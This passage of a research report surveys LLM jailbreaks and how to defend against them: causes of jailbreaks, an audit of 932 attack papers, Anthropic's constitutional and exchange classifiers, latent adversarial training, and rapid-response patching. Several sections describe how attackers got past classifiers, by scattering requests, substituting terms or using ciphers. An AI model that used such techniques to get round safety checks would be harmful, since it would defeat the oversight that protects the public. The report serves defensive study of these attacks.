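Training against one family of jailbreaks did not stop other kinds. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and the model refused every request framed as role play, including a harmless one. Other jailbreak methods still worked on all 32 requests.

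Developers have since replaced all three models, so the success rates are out of date, but the prediction about capability still looks sound. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in a particular simple cipher but that a successor might. Most of the jailbreaks in the 2026 study of frontier models rely on ciphers.

*Jailbroken* acknowledges that it could confirm the causes only indirectly, because the companies did not publish the models' weights or training data. Its experiments measured only the models' behaviour and did not examine their internal workings.

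### Turning the causes into predictions

Mismatched generalisation is too broad on its own to count as knowledge of a weakness. It yields a prediction only when someone names an ability that safety training does not cover.

A developer could predict new attacks by making an inventory of every language, format and medium the model handles, measuring for each how well the model performs harmless tasks and how often it refuses harmful ones. Wherever the model performs well but seldom refuses, it has a weakness, even if no attacker has used it. The inventory thus provides a rule for finding new weaknesses, which the theory alone lacks. It would still have gaps, because abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, as Wei and colleagues note, and developers cannot measure an ability they have not thought of.

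Competing objectives are harder to list because an attacker can set almost any harmless aim against refusal. As of April 2025, Peláez-González and colleagues knew of no research on finding such aims automatically. People chose the type of aim, and programs then wrote variations on it. Defenders could explain attacks of this kind but had no systematic way to predict new ones.

Peláez-González and colleagues added a third cause, lack of robustness. This is when safety training covers some harmful requests too thinly, so a small change to the wording can defeat the refusal. They put optimised suffixes in this category. They distinguish it from mismatched generalisation, which concerns requests that safety training does not cover at all.

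This addition makes the account more complete, but it came after the attacks it explains, so it cannot count as a successful prediction. The line between no coverage and thin coverage also depends on training data that outsiders rarely see.

Researchers can also assign similar attacks to different causes. Wei and colleagues use competing objectives to explain the attack that dictates how a reply begins. Peláez-González and colleagues use mismatched generalisation to explain a similar attack, in which the attacker writes the opening directly into the model's reply. Each explanation has a rationale, but a developer who wants to repair the cause needs to know which one is right.

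The 2025 taxonomy contains something close to a proper forecast. It found no research on attacks that combine competing objectives with images, but suggested that such attacks might be possible, with the conflicting objectives split between text and image or both placed in the image. The suggestion is dated and names a cause and a medium, but it sets no deadline or threshold for success. A survey can also overlook existing work, so anyone scoring the forecast would first have to check that no such attack had appeared before April 2025.

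### An audit of 932 papers

In May 2026, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks published a much larger map that also shows where it is empty. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected 932 papers from 2023 to April 2026 on attacks against language models. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks, then merged duplicates, including one attack that appeared under 29 names, into 2,521 groups.

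They sorted these into a hierarchy with 507 categories at its lowest level. Of those, 401 contained at least one attack from the papers. The team wrote the other 106 by drawing on other security literature or reasoning about what an attacker might do.

The team also placed all 507 categories on a grid. The rows are the attacker's targets, and the columns are techniques, each defined by the defence that would stop it. For example, obfuscation would fail against a model that could decode every representation, and indirect injection would fail against one that always distinguished its user's instructions from text in outside documents. The grid covers more than jailbreaks, which fall mainly in its top row.

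| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | Empty | 13 |
| Control of tools and actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | Empty |
| Disclosure of information | 10 | 8 | 4 | Empty | Empty | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | Empty | 4 | 7 |

Several of the five empty cells cover attacks that people have already tried, so they don't predict new ones. One is for attacks that extract information through instructions hidden in outside data. Two public benchmarks already test this, according to the same audit. Another is for attacks that disrupt a service through images, audio or video. The collection contained such attacks, but the classification put them in neighbouring cells. A third is for harmful output through indirect injection. Iyer and colleagues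 mention demonstrated attacks of this kind, which hide a persuasive or disguised request in outside text.

The remaining two cells have no known example in the paper. An attack in one cell would require manipulating the internal activations of a working AI agent, which outsiders can rarely access. An attack in the other, extracting information through an image, would require getting past two defences at once. Both attacks are possible, but the grid does not show that either is likely.

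The grid is more convincing as a guide to testing. Iyer and colleagues found that the three main benchmarks they examined together cover at most six of the 24 cells, and three more benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of these benchmarks covers disruption of service or attacks on model internals, although published attacks of both kinds work. A developer can use this result without waiting to see whether a prediction comes true.

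### Scoring the 106 empty categories

The 106 categories without examples are more specific than the empty cells, so they make better forecasts. They include hiding instructions in sound and placing them in calendar invitations. An invitation is another outside document that an AI agent may read, so an attack through one would be a new variant of a known family. Correctly forecasting a new variant could still help a developer, but it would not show that the map can predict a new family or weakness.

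The scorers would first remove every category that already had an example elsewhere. They would then freeze the list and collect attacks published after its release. Judges would assign each attack to a category without knowing which categories had been empty. An attack would count only if it reached a success rate set in advance.

Suppose 80 of the 106 categories survive the first check, and researchers publish 300 attacks in the following year. The judges place 270 of them in categories that already had examples and 18 in categories that were empty, and the other 12 fit no category. The 18 attacks fall in 12 of the 80 empty categories, so 15% of the forecasts came true. Of the 30 attacks outside the known categories, the map predicted 18, or 60%.

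Predicting 60% of the attacks is impressive only if it would have been hard to do without the map. If a security engineer with no map could write a list of 80 ideas that anticipated 17 of the same 30 attacks, the map would have contributed almost nothing. A fair test therefore needs a second list, written without the map at the same time and just as specific.

The judging would also have to be more consistent than it was in the audit. Two experts who independently classified 115 attacks agreed on which of the 507 categories to use in 70.4% of cases, and on the cell of the grid in 86.1%. In most disagreements, one expert accepted the program's choice while the other preferred a more specific category nearby. An empty category is often a specific one with a broader neighbour, so these disagreements could produce false hits. In the example, misplacing 5% of the 270 familiar attacks in empty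 categories would add about 14 false hits to the 18.

Iyer and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the category boundaries to fit the attacks in the collection, and added two categories after the program had finished sorting. That is a reasonable way to build a catalogue, but it means the good fit with attacks up to April 2026 is not evidence that the categories can predict new ones. The published version can only be tested on later attacks.

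### How many new attacks are new to the map

Iyer and colleagues report that the novelty rate has settled at about 18%, which they interpret to mean that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. If so, a defender with a complete map would still regularly face attacks the map did not cover.

The figure is the share of all 6,366 mentions in which a paper presented the attack as its own (1,173 mentions, after corrections). Most of the others are older attacks that papers cite or use for comparison. In the first half of 2026, the average paper mentioned 6.8 attacks and presented 1.4 of them as new, a rate of about 20%. If papers had cited more old attacks, the rate would have fallen even with no change in what attackers were inventing.

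Counting each distinct attack once gives a very different result. Of the 2,521 groups, 1,133 (45%) still counted as new after the team's checks. But this figure also relies on what authors presented as new, and an attack that is new to the literature can still fit an existing category.

The share of attacks that fit nowhere on the map is the number that matters for prediction. The classification left 161 groups without a category, and the team dropped them after reviewing them by hand. Many were vague labels or were not attacks on language models. Only 41 of the 161 had been presented as new. About eight of these were borderline, but the team judged that none was a type of attack missing from the taxonomy.

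On that reading, almost all the attacks fit categories already on the map. But some categories are very broad. Sixty of them each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for small changes to images, contains 126, including 40 that their authors described as new. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting it into at least four parts. If they had done so before the newest attacks appeared, some of those attacks might have had no category.

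Whether an attack counts as new depends on how broad the categories are, because a broad enough category covers any attack, while overly narrow ones make every change of wording a new attack. One way to choose the breadth is to test whether a single defence built from a few attacks in a category also stops the rest. If it does not, the category is too broad for a defender's purposes, even if its attacks seem to belong together.

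The audit does not include this test. Its columns refer to ideal defences, such as safety training that withstands all social manipulation. No developer can build such a defence, so a developer cannot yet learn how to stop an attack by placing it in the persuasion column.

The automatic extraction probably also favoured familiar attacks. An expert who read 13 of the papers found that Gemini had missed nine of the 85 attacks they described, and all nine were among the less well known. The most unusual attacks, which would be the hardest test of the map, are therefore the most likely to be missing from it.

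### Whether new attacks recombine old ones

Advocates of prediction can accept that attackers will keep producing new attacks if most of them recombine known parts. The processor researchers found four of their six attacks by completing a table of known components and strategies. If jailbreaks work the same way, defenders can generate combinations themselves and test them before attackers do.

There is a fair amount of evidence for recombination. Peláez-González and colleagues examined ten published text attacks that draw on more than one cause, and argue that such attacks can be broken into stages that each exploit only one. Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve defences without a fundamentally new attack. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents searching for better attack algorithms made most of their progress by recombining and tuning existing components, although the researchers suspect that new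 ideas were rare because of their set-up rather than an inherent limit.

Some of this agreement may come from the way people describe attacks. Almost any attack is a recombination of known parts if the parts are defined broadly enough. Researchers also tend to build on published methods, which makes their attacks look more derivative than those of someone starting from scratch. Testing the claim properly would require fixing a list of parts and then checking whether later attacks used only those parts.

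Even if the claim is true, a model protected against each part of an attack may still be vulnerable to the combination. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) combined three familiar techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% for individual methods to 71.4% for the combination. They think that handling several demanding tasks at once leaves the model less capacity to judge safety, but they did not test this explanation against others.

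The result is weaker than the percentages make it look. They represent success on one and on five of only seven harmful topics. The published comparison reports only one of the three techniques on its own, so it does not show that the combination beat each of the other two. One pair of techniques also did as well as all three together.

The older results from Wei and colleagues allow a better comparison. One of their attacks combined three techniques that separately succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4. An attacker who tried them one after another would succeed on about 61% of requests if the outcomes were independent. The combination succeeded on 56%, so it mainly saved the attacker some attempts. On Claude v1.3, the separate rates were 0%, 16% and 38%. Trying the techniques in turn would succeed on about 48% of requests under the same assumption, but the combination succeeded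 on 66%. These figures are rough because they come from only 32 requests, but they suggest that techniques sometimes strengthen each other and that a developer cannot work out the risk of a combination from tests of its parts.

The seventeen mechanisms in the MLCommons catalogue can be combined into 136 pairs and 680 groups of three, not counting variations in wording or order. A developer could test most of these automatically. Training on enough examples of each would be much harder and would still leave out larger combinations.

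A map of causes could make the task smaller. If a developer removed the cause a technique depends on, that technique should stop contributing to any combination. Training a model to refuse examples of the technique does not guarantee this, because the cause may still operate when the technique is combined with others. Peláez-González and colleagues consider mixed attacks the most persistent threat because defences against one type of vulnerability leave the others available. The developer would therefore have to address every cause that the combination can fall back on. Wei and colleagues doubted that developers could do this for one such cause, competing objectives, without changing how they train models from the start.

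## The case for defences that need no knowledge of the attack

A developer who tries to remove the causes of jailbreaks has to deal with all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Advocates of attack-agnostic defence would instead target the harmful help that attackers want from the model. Attackers can vary their prompts without limit, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives this help. A safeguard that always recognised it would stop the attack, whatever method the attacker used.

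A role-play prompt, a request in a rare language and a meaningless suffix may all lead a model to write much the same instructions for making a nerve agent. A guardrail that recognises the instructions can block all three, and in principle it can block an attack of any of the four grades of novelty. The developer still has to predict which harms to guard against, but that can be easier than predicting attacks. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists the chemicals that worry governments most.

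### Turning written rules into a guardrail

Anthropic has tested one defence of this kind at length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They permit school chemistry, facts about common medicines and dozens of other harmless topics. Without the permitted list, the classifier would refuse too many innocent questions about chemistry.

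The team then turned the rules into training data. A helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse, wrote requests covering every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs translated and rephrased this text and combined some of it with known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also wrote new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The method therefore does use knowledge of attacks. This knowledge probably helped, because classifiers trained on more kinds of transformation generally did better.

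Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on the data. The input classifier reads the prompt and looks for forbidden requests. It also looks for attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unintelligible on its own. The output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. During training, the output classifier minimises

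$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Each term in the sum penalises a wrong estimate of $y$ from the first $k$ tokens alone, which trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, continues to train the classifier to predict text, which limits overfitting. In an automated test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped too late to prevent harm in only 1.17% of cases.

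### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an average answer from a helpful-only model.

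The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400, and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across several reports. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but it had benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

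The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. The test showed that a very strict guardrail can resist many determined people, but not whether one usable in a product could do the same.

The best attackers rarely relied on well-known jailbreaks. They reworded the questions to look innocent, or asked for very long answers that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. This is plausible for the long answers, but innocent rewording is more worrying because a real attacker can also make a harmful exchange look like a permitted one.

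A partial success may still be of little use to someone without expertise. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must work. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with detailed help and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assume, generously, that an attacker would get detailed help for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance per step is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$. For ten steps, the chance of completing the process falls from about 60% with an unguarded model to about 7% with a guarded one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the attacker notices a mistake and asks again, which would make the guardrail less protective than these numbers suggest.

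The team next built cheaper classifiers for the chemical-weapons rules and tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from the training data. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% with only its safety training. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Both increases are tolerable, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and the participants in the bounty programme never attacked the cheaper system.

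The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, which is consistent with the argument for attack-agnostic defence. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar prompt can still produce a familiar kind of answer. They also found that many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks damaged the model's answers, which made the answers look more suspicious. This part of the advantage would disappear against a jailbreak that left the answers intact.

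### Judging the answer together with the prompt

A year later, Anthropic reported that people had found universal jailbreaks for a practical version of the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set its thresholds so that it refused about one in a thousand harmless requests from a public collection of conversations. Four jailbreaks each got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Finding one took 27 hours on average.

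These attackers exploited the output classifier's lack of access to the prompt. Some scattered a request through a longer, harmless text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model replace sensitive terms in its answer with innocent ones, so that only someone who had read the prompt could understand it. The input classifier might then receive only fragments of the request, while the output classifier received harmless-looking text about something else.

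Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, along with everything that came before. A substitution that is invisible in the answer alone is easier to recognise next to the prompt that set it up. A scattered request is also easier to detect once the model begins to put it together. The existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so the team did not need a new training method.

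The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, the team first put a small classifier in front of a larger one, which examined only the exchanges that the small one flagged. In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. It multiplies the main model's internal activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. This adds almost no computation, since the main model already computes the activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

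The table below compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
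| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large and clear, but the differences in robustness are less certain because the counts are so small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. Judging answers in context therefore probably helps, though the questions and rewards also changed between tests. There were too few vulnerabilities to show that the final system is more robust than the two before it.

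In about 1,700 hours of final testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, even at half the detail. Nobody in the bounty programme had found a jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence that matched an unguarded model on every question, either. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month-long shadow deployment, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the system judged real requests without controlling the answers. This rate is good evidence of how much the system would inconvenience ordinary users, but not of how many real attackers would get through.

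### Changing activations instead of inputs

A guardrail leaves the main model as vulnerable as before. Developers can also try to make the model itself resist attacks that nobody has described. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, adapted the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues for this purpose. They divide a network into early layers $f$, which turn an input $x$ into internal activations, and later layers $g$, which turn these into an output. Ordinary adversarial training changes $x$, whereas latent adversarial training changes $f(x)$:

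$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The two steps work as in ordinary adversarial training, except that the change $\delta_i$ applies to the activations and its size cannot exceed $\epsilon$.

A change to activations has a definite size because activations are lists of numbers, whereas the distance between a jailbreak and the plain request is hard to measure. Casper and colleagues also expect a failure to be easier to provoke in the activations than by searching all possible inputs, because activations represent concepts more compactly. If so, training on one region of activations could protect against many prompts that nobody has thought of. However, the developer still has no principled way to choose $\epsilon$ or to tell which real attacks a given value covers.

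The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and none of them used jailbreaks. For images, the team tested 18 kinds of attack that were absent from training. Latent training improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most models were less robust to the new attacks after ordinary adversarial training than before it. For a text classifier facing adversarial examples written by people, latent training's advantage was only 1.1%. With Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, the team measured how strongly training suppressed undesirable text, but did not have anyone attack the model.

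Language models represent refusal largely along one direction in their activations, and someone who can run the model on their own computer can remove that direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) later removed it from three versions of Llama 2 7B. Afterwards, the version with latent training refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the standard version 20.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The third version, trained with changes to the earliest activations, which represent the words of the input, refused 38.1%.

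Abbas and colleagues attribute the result to a more concentrated representation of refusal. After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the standard model. Training that makes the model's internal representation of refusal clearer may also make it easier to remove. This matters most for models with public weights, since users of a hosted service can't edit its activations. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, base their training on this kind of removal, which they regard as the mechanism that adversarial attacks share.

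### Three ways to prepare without attack examples

More recent methods apply the same idea to jailbreaks. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, generate likely future jailbreak prompts with a system called IMAGINE and train the model to refuse them. *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) simulates the activations a jailbreak might cause. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, train a detector only on plain requests and test it on jailbreaks.

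| Method | Training material | Attacks in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | 600 pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests, used to generate further prompts | Five published methods | On Llama 3.1 8B, success fell from 76% to 4%, from 36% to 0% and from 100% to 78% for the three strongest attacks |
| Activation simulation | 500 ordinary requests and 1,500 harmful or borderline ones, no jailbreaks | Six published methods | Success mostly below 5% on three models |
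| ALERT | Plain harmful requests and similar harmless ones, no jailbreaks | Three published methods | Average accuracy of 96%, 90% and 94% on three models |

IMAGINE aims to fill the space between ordinary safety data and real jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues first train a model to hide a harmful request inside an innocent scenario. They then train six variants of it, one after another. Each learns to write prompts that stay on the harmful topic but whose activations lie far from those of earlier variants' prompts.

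IMAGINE's results vary a lot between attacks. On Qwen2.5 7B, its prompts alone reduced one attack's success rate from 48% to 8%, but left two others at 90% and 92%. When Liu and colleagues added the prompts to existing safety data, the attack at 90% fell to 10% or less, but the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is a poor result for prediction, because ReNeLLM wraps requests in innocent scenarios, as IMAGINE does, and Liu and colleagues name it as an example of what IMAGINE imitates. On Llama 3.1, one ordinary safety dataset reduced ReNeLLM's success rate to 24%, compared with 78% for IMAGINE. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the team tested each attack on only about 50 requests. They checked that the models kept their general knowledge, but did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

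Activation simulation starts from a request that the model refuses. A program looks for changes to the activations that strongly alter the model's later processing, without labels showing which changes resemble a jailbreak. A small network learns to push the changed activations back towards refusal while leaving those of ordinary requests alone. The program then searches for changes that the network handles badly, and the cycle repeats. The main result comes from the official abstract of *Steering Beyond the Support*, but the training figures in the table come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, so they are less certain.

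According to the summary, the new method, activation simulation, is hardly better than older defences at stopping fixed attacks. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average score for harmful compliance was 59.7 with no defence, 6.7 with a form of latent adversarial training, 5.4 with Circuit Breakers and 5.3 with activation simulation. Activation simulation improved more on over-refusal, refusing 16% to 23% of harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics, while the two older defences refused roughly 30% to 80%.

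ALERT reads activations from an early layer of the model, so it can stop a request before the model begins to answer. Lin and colleagues looked for internal features that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests but similarly to harmful requests and jailbreaks. They trained two small classifiers on these features and averaged the results. ALERT gives less weight to tokens with unusual activations, so the noise in a jailbreak does not obscure the request inside it.

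ALERT's classifiers saw no jailbreaks in training, but Lin and colleagues used jailbreak examples to choose the layer and features. The examples used to choose the layer came from AutoDAN, one of the three test attacks. The comparison with other detectors is also uneven, because several were designed to use jailbreak examples and had to work without them. ALERT's average accuracy was still 10 to 39 percentage points higher than the next best detector's.

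Accuracy is a poor guide to false positives in ordinary use, since about half the test prompts were jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues also publish an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives. For Llama 3 on one benchmark, the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that ALERT caught almost every jailbreak from two of the attacks but also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. The team had written these harmless prompts to resemble harmful ones, so the rate for everyday requests should be lower. It would have to be about 200 times lower to match the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final system.

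### Harm that does not look harmful

Every successful jailbreak produces harmful help, but the answer can be disguised as long as the attacker can decode it. A guardrail has to recognise the harm in whatever form the model writes it, and attackers can vary that form just as they vary their prompts. Exchange classifiers reduce this problem by judging the answer in context, but they still have to detect the harm in disguised text.

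Disguising a request usually makes the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that scattered the request and obscured the answer. An attacker who gets past the guardrail this way may therefore receive bad instructions. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. Models are also getting better at ciphers, which probably shrinks the loss over time. A probe may have an advantage because it reads the activations of the same model that has to interpret the disguised request.

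Attacks that divide a harmful task into parts are harder to stop. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 test tried this, using parts that seemed innocent. If an attacker asks for each part in a separate conversation, there may be no forbidden help in any single exchange, so even a perfect exchange classifier would have nothing to flag. A developer could also block the parts, but many of them would be ordinary scientific questions. Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters applies to this kind of case.

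### Harms that nobody listed

The developer also has to write down the forbidden topics in advance. The chemical-weapons rules refer to particular schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they would not clearly cover a dangerous substance that the schedules omit. A new kind of harm can therefore get past the classifiers without any jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues can revise the rules and generate new training data quickly, but somebody has to notice the omission first.

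Broad rules are also likely to produce more false positives than narrow ones. With the improved method, rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% in real traffic, compared with the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. Later systems have much lower refusal rates, so false positives can be reduced, but each topic a developer covers adds more of them.

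Weapons are a favourable case because few people have a legitimate need for detailed production instructions. In software security, the same answer can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5, for example, also interrupted more routine coding. It was easy to foresee that people might misuse a model to find vulnerabilities, but hard to separate that misuse from ordinary work.

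### The shortage of adaptive tests

The published tests of IMAGINE and ALERT do not include an attacker who adapts to the defence. One of the attacks used to test ALERT is called Adaptive Attack, but it comes from earlier work on prompt injection and was not adapted to ALERT. An attacker who knew which activations the detector reads could search for a prompt that keeps them looking harmless.

Activation simulation has faced a limited version of this test. The Paper Notes summary reports an average score of 7.1 for standard attacks on the defended Mistral model. The score rose to 12.6 when the attacker optimised a text suffix against the defended model, and to 15.5 when the attacker also tried to weaken the steering. Both are far below the undefended model's 63.3 in that comparison, so these attacks weakened the defence without defeating it. But the tests adapted only one attack family. The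 summary also lists ciphers as a likely gap, because the activations they cause may lie outside the region the simulation can reach. This would be a serious gap, because ciphers are common in jailbreaks of frontier models.

Circuit Breakers did about as well as activation simulation on fixed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' adapted attack defeated Circuit Breakers every time. The fixed tests could not have shown whether the two defences differ in how well they resist an informed attacker.

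Anthropic's classifiers have the strongest record, because hundreds of people who knew their general design were offered money to break them. Those people lacked some of the advantages that Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search, such as a numerical score after every attempt. The experts who broke the two-classifier system used automated tools, so the bounty results probably overstate how well the system would resist a well-equipped attacker. Sharma and colleagues expect continued testing to reveal more vulnerabilities, and recommend combining the classifiers with rapid repairs and monitoring for new jailbreaks.

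## The case for fast response instead of prediction

Advocates of fast response accept that some new jailbreaks will get past any safeguard, and try to limit how long each one works. Whether or not anyone foresaw a jailbreak, it may do little harm if it stops working the next day and can do a lot if it works for a year. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a defence that withstands every attack. They noted that outsiders often broke published defences soon after release; representation rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers, lasted only hours.

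### The harm window

A new jailbreak can do harm from its first use until a repair takes effect. During this harm window, the developer has to notice the jailbreak, build a repair and deploy it. If attackers obtain harmful answers at a steady rate $r$, the number they obtain in total is

$$H = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{deploy}})$$

Suppose attackers obtain 40 harmful answers a day. The developer takes ten days to notice the jailbreak, three to build a repair and one to deploy it, so attackers obtain 40 × 14 = 560 answers. Building the repair in half a day would reduce the total to 460. Noticing the jailbreak after two days, with the repair still taking three days to build, would reduce it to 240. In this example, faster noticing prevents more harmful answers than faster repair because noticing takes up ten of the 14 days.

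Use of a jailbreak usually grows after someone posts it, because other people copy it. If attackers start with five harmful answers a day and the rate doubles every three days, they get about 530 in 14 days but only about 65 in six. In this example, shortening the window by 57% prevents 88% of the harmful answers.

The formula covers one jailbreak, so the harm over a year also depends on how often attackers find another. Finding one can be cheap. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers reliably broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions. A model that holds in one test may still have jailbreaks. Less than three weeks earlier, a British government agency had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, as Kahn (2026) reported in the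 magazine *Fortune*. OpenAI may have fixed them in the meantime, or the agency may have tried harder.

### Repairing from one example

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few successful ones. They used six attack strategies: rewording a request automatically, hiding it inside an innocent task, persuading the model to add a warning instead of refusing, giving many examples in a long context, escalating gradually, and using ciphers. They attacked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind an existing guardrail that screened its inputs.

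The main technique, which Peng and colleagues call proliferation, is to expand each observed jailbreak into many similar ones. A language model summarises how the observed example works, then writes a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 such prompts per strategy and compared five ways of using them.

| Method | How it uses the generated jailbreaks | Result |
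|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the guardrail further on them | Largest reduction in attack success, including on unseen variants |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns that match them | Strong on the observed strategy, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts | Much weaker on unseen variants |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guardrail the five examples most similar to each new prompt | Loses less on unseen variants |
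| Defence prompt | Adds protective text to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on unseen variants |

With one observed example per strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks that used the same strategy and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Training the guardrail on repeated copies of the single example left an average attack success rate of about 12% across both test sets, compared with 1.3% after training on the 1,000 generated examples. Using a stronger model to write the examples also helped, but less consistently.

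With this improvement, refusals of ordinary user requests rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues had set the threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. They suspect the rise was small partly because they trained the guardrail on harmless requests from the same collection they used for the test.

The 15-fold figure covers only unseen variants of the six observed strategies, not new families of attack. For ciphers, the defender saw an example in one code and then faced another. For the many-example attack, the variant used more examples. These are grade 2 attacks at most, and the benchmark never left a whole strategy out of the training data. A new family would therefore have its own harm window before the developer had an example to expand.

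Even after a 15-fold reduction, attackers in the illustrative case above who kept trying variants would obtain about 2.7 answers a day, or roughly 970 in a year. That is more than the 560 they obtained before the repair, so the developer would have to keep monitoring and repairing the system. The attackers in the benchmark also did not study the repaired system. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew how the developer responds might design an attack with that response in mind.

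All three target models are now out of date, and this report has no comparable figures for their successors. Fast response has had some influence on practice. When Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a targeted classifier built in response to a report. Other researchers have built detectors that retrain themselves on recent traffic.

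### Detecting an unknown attack source

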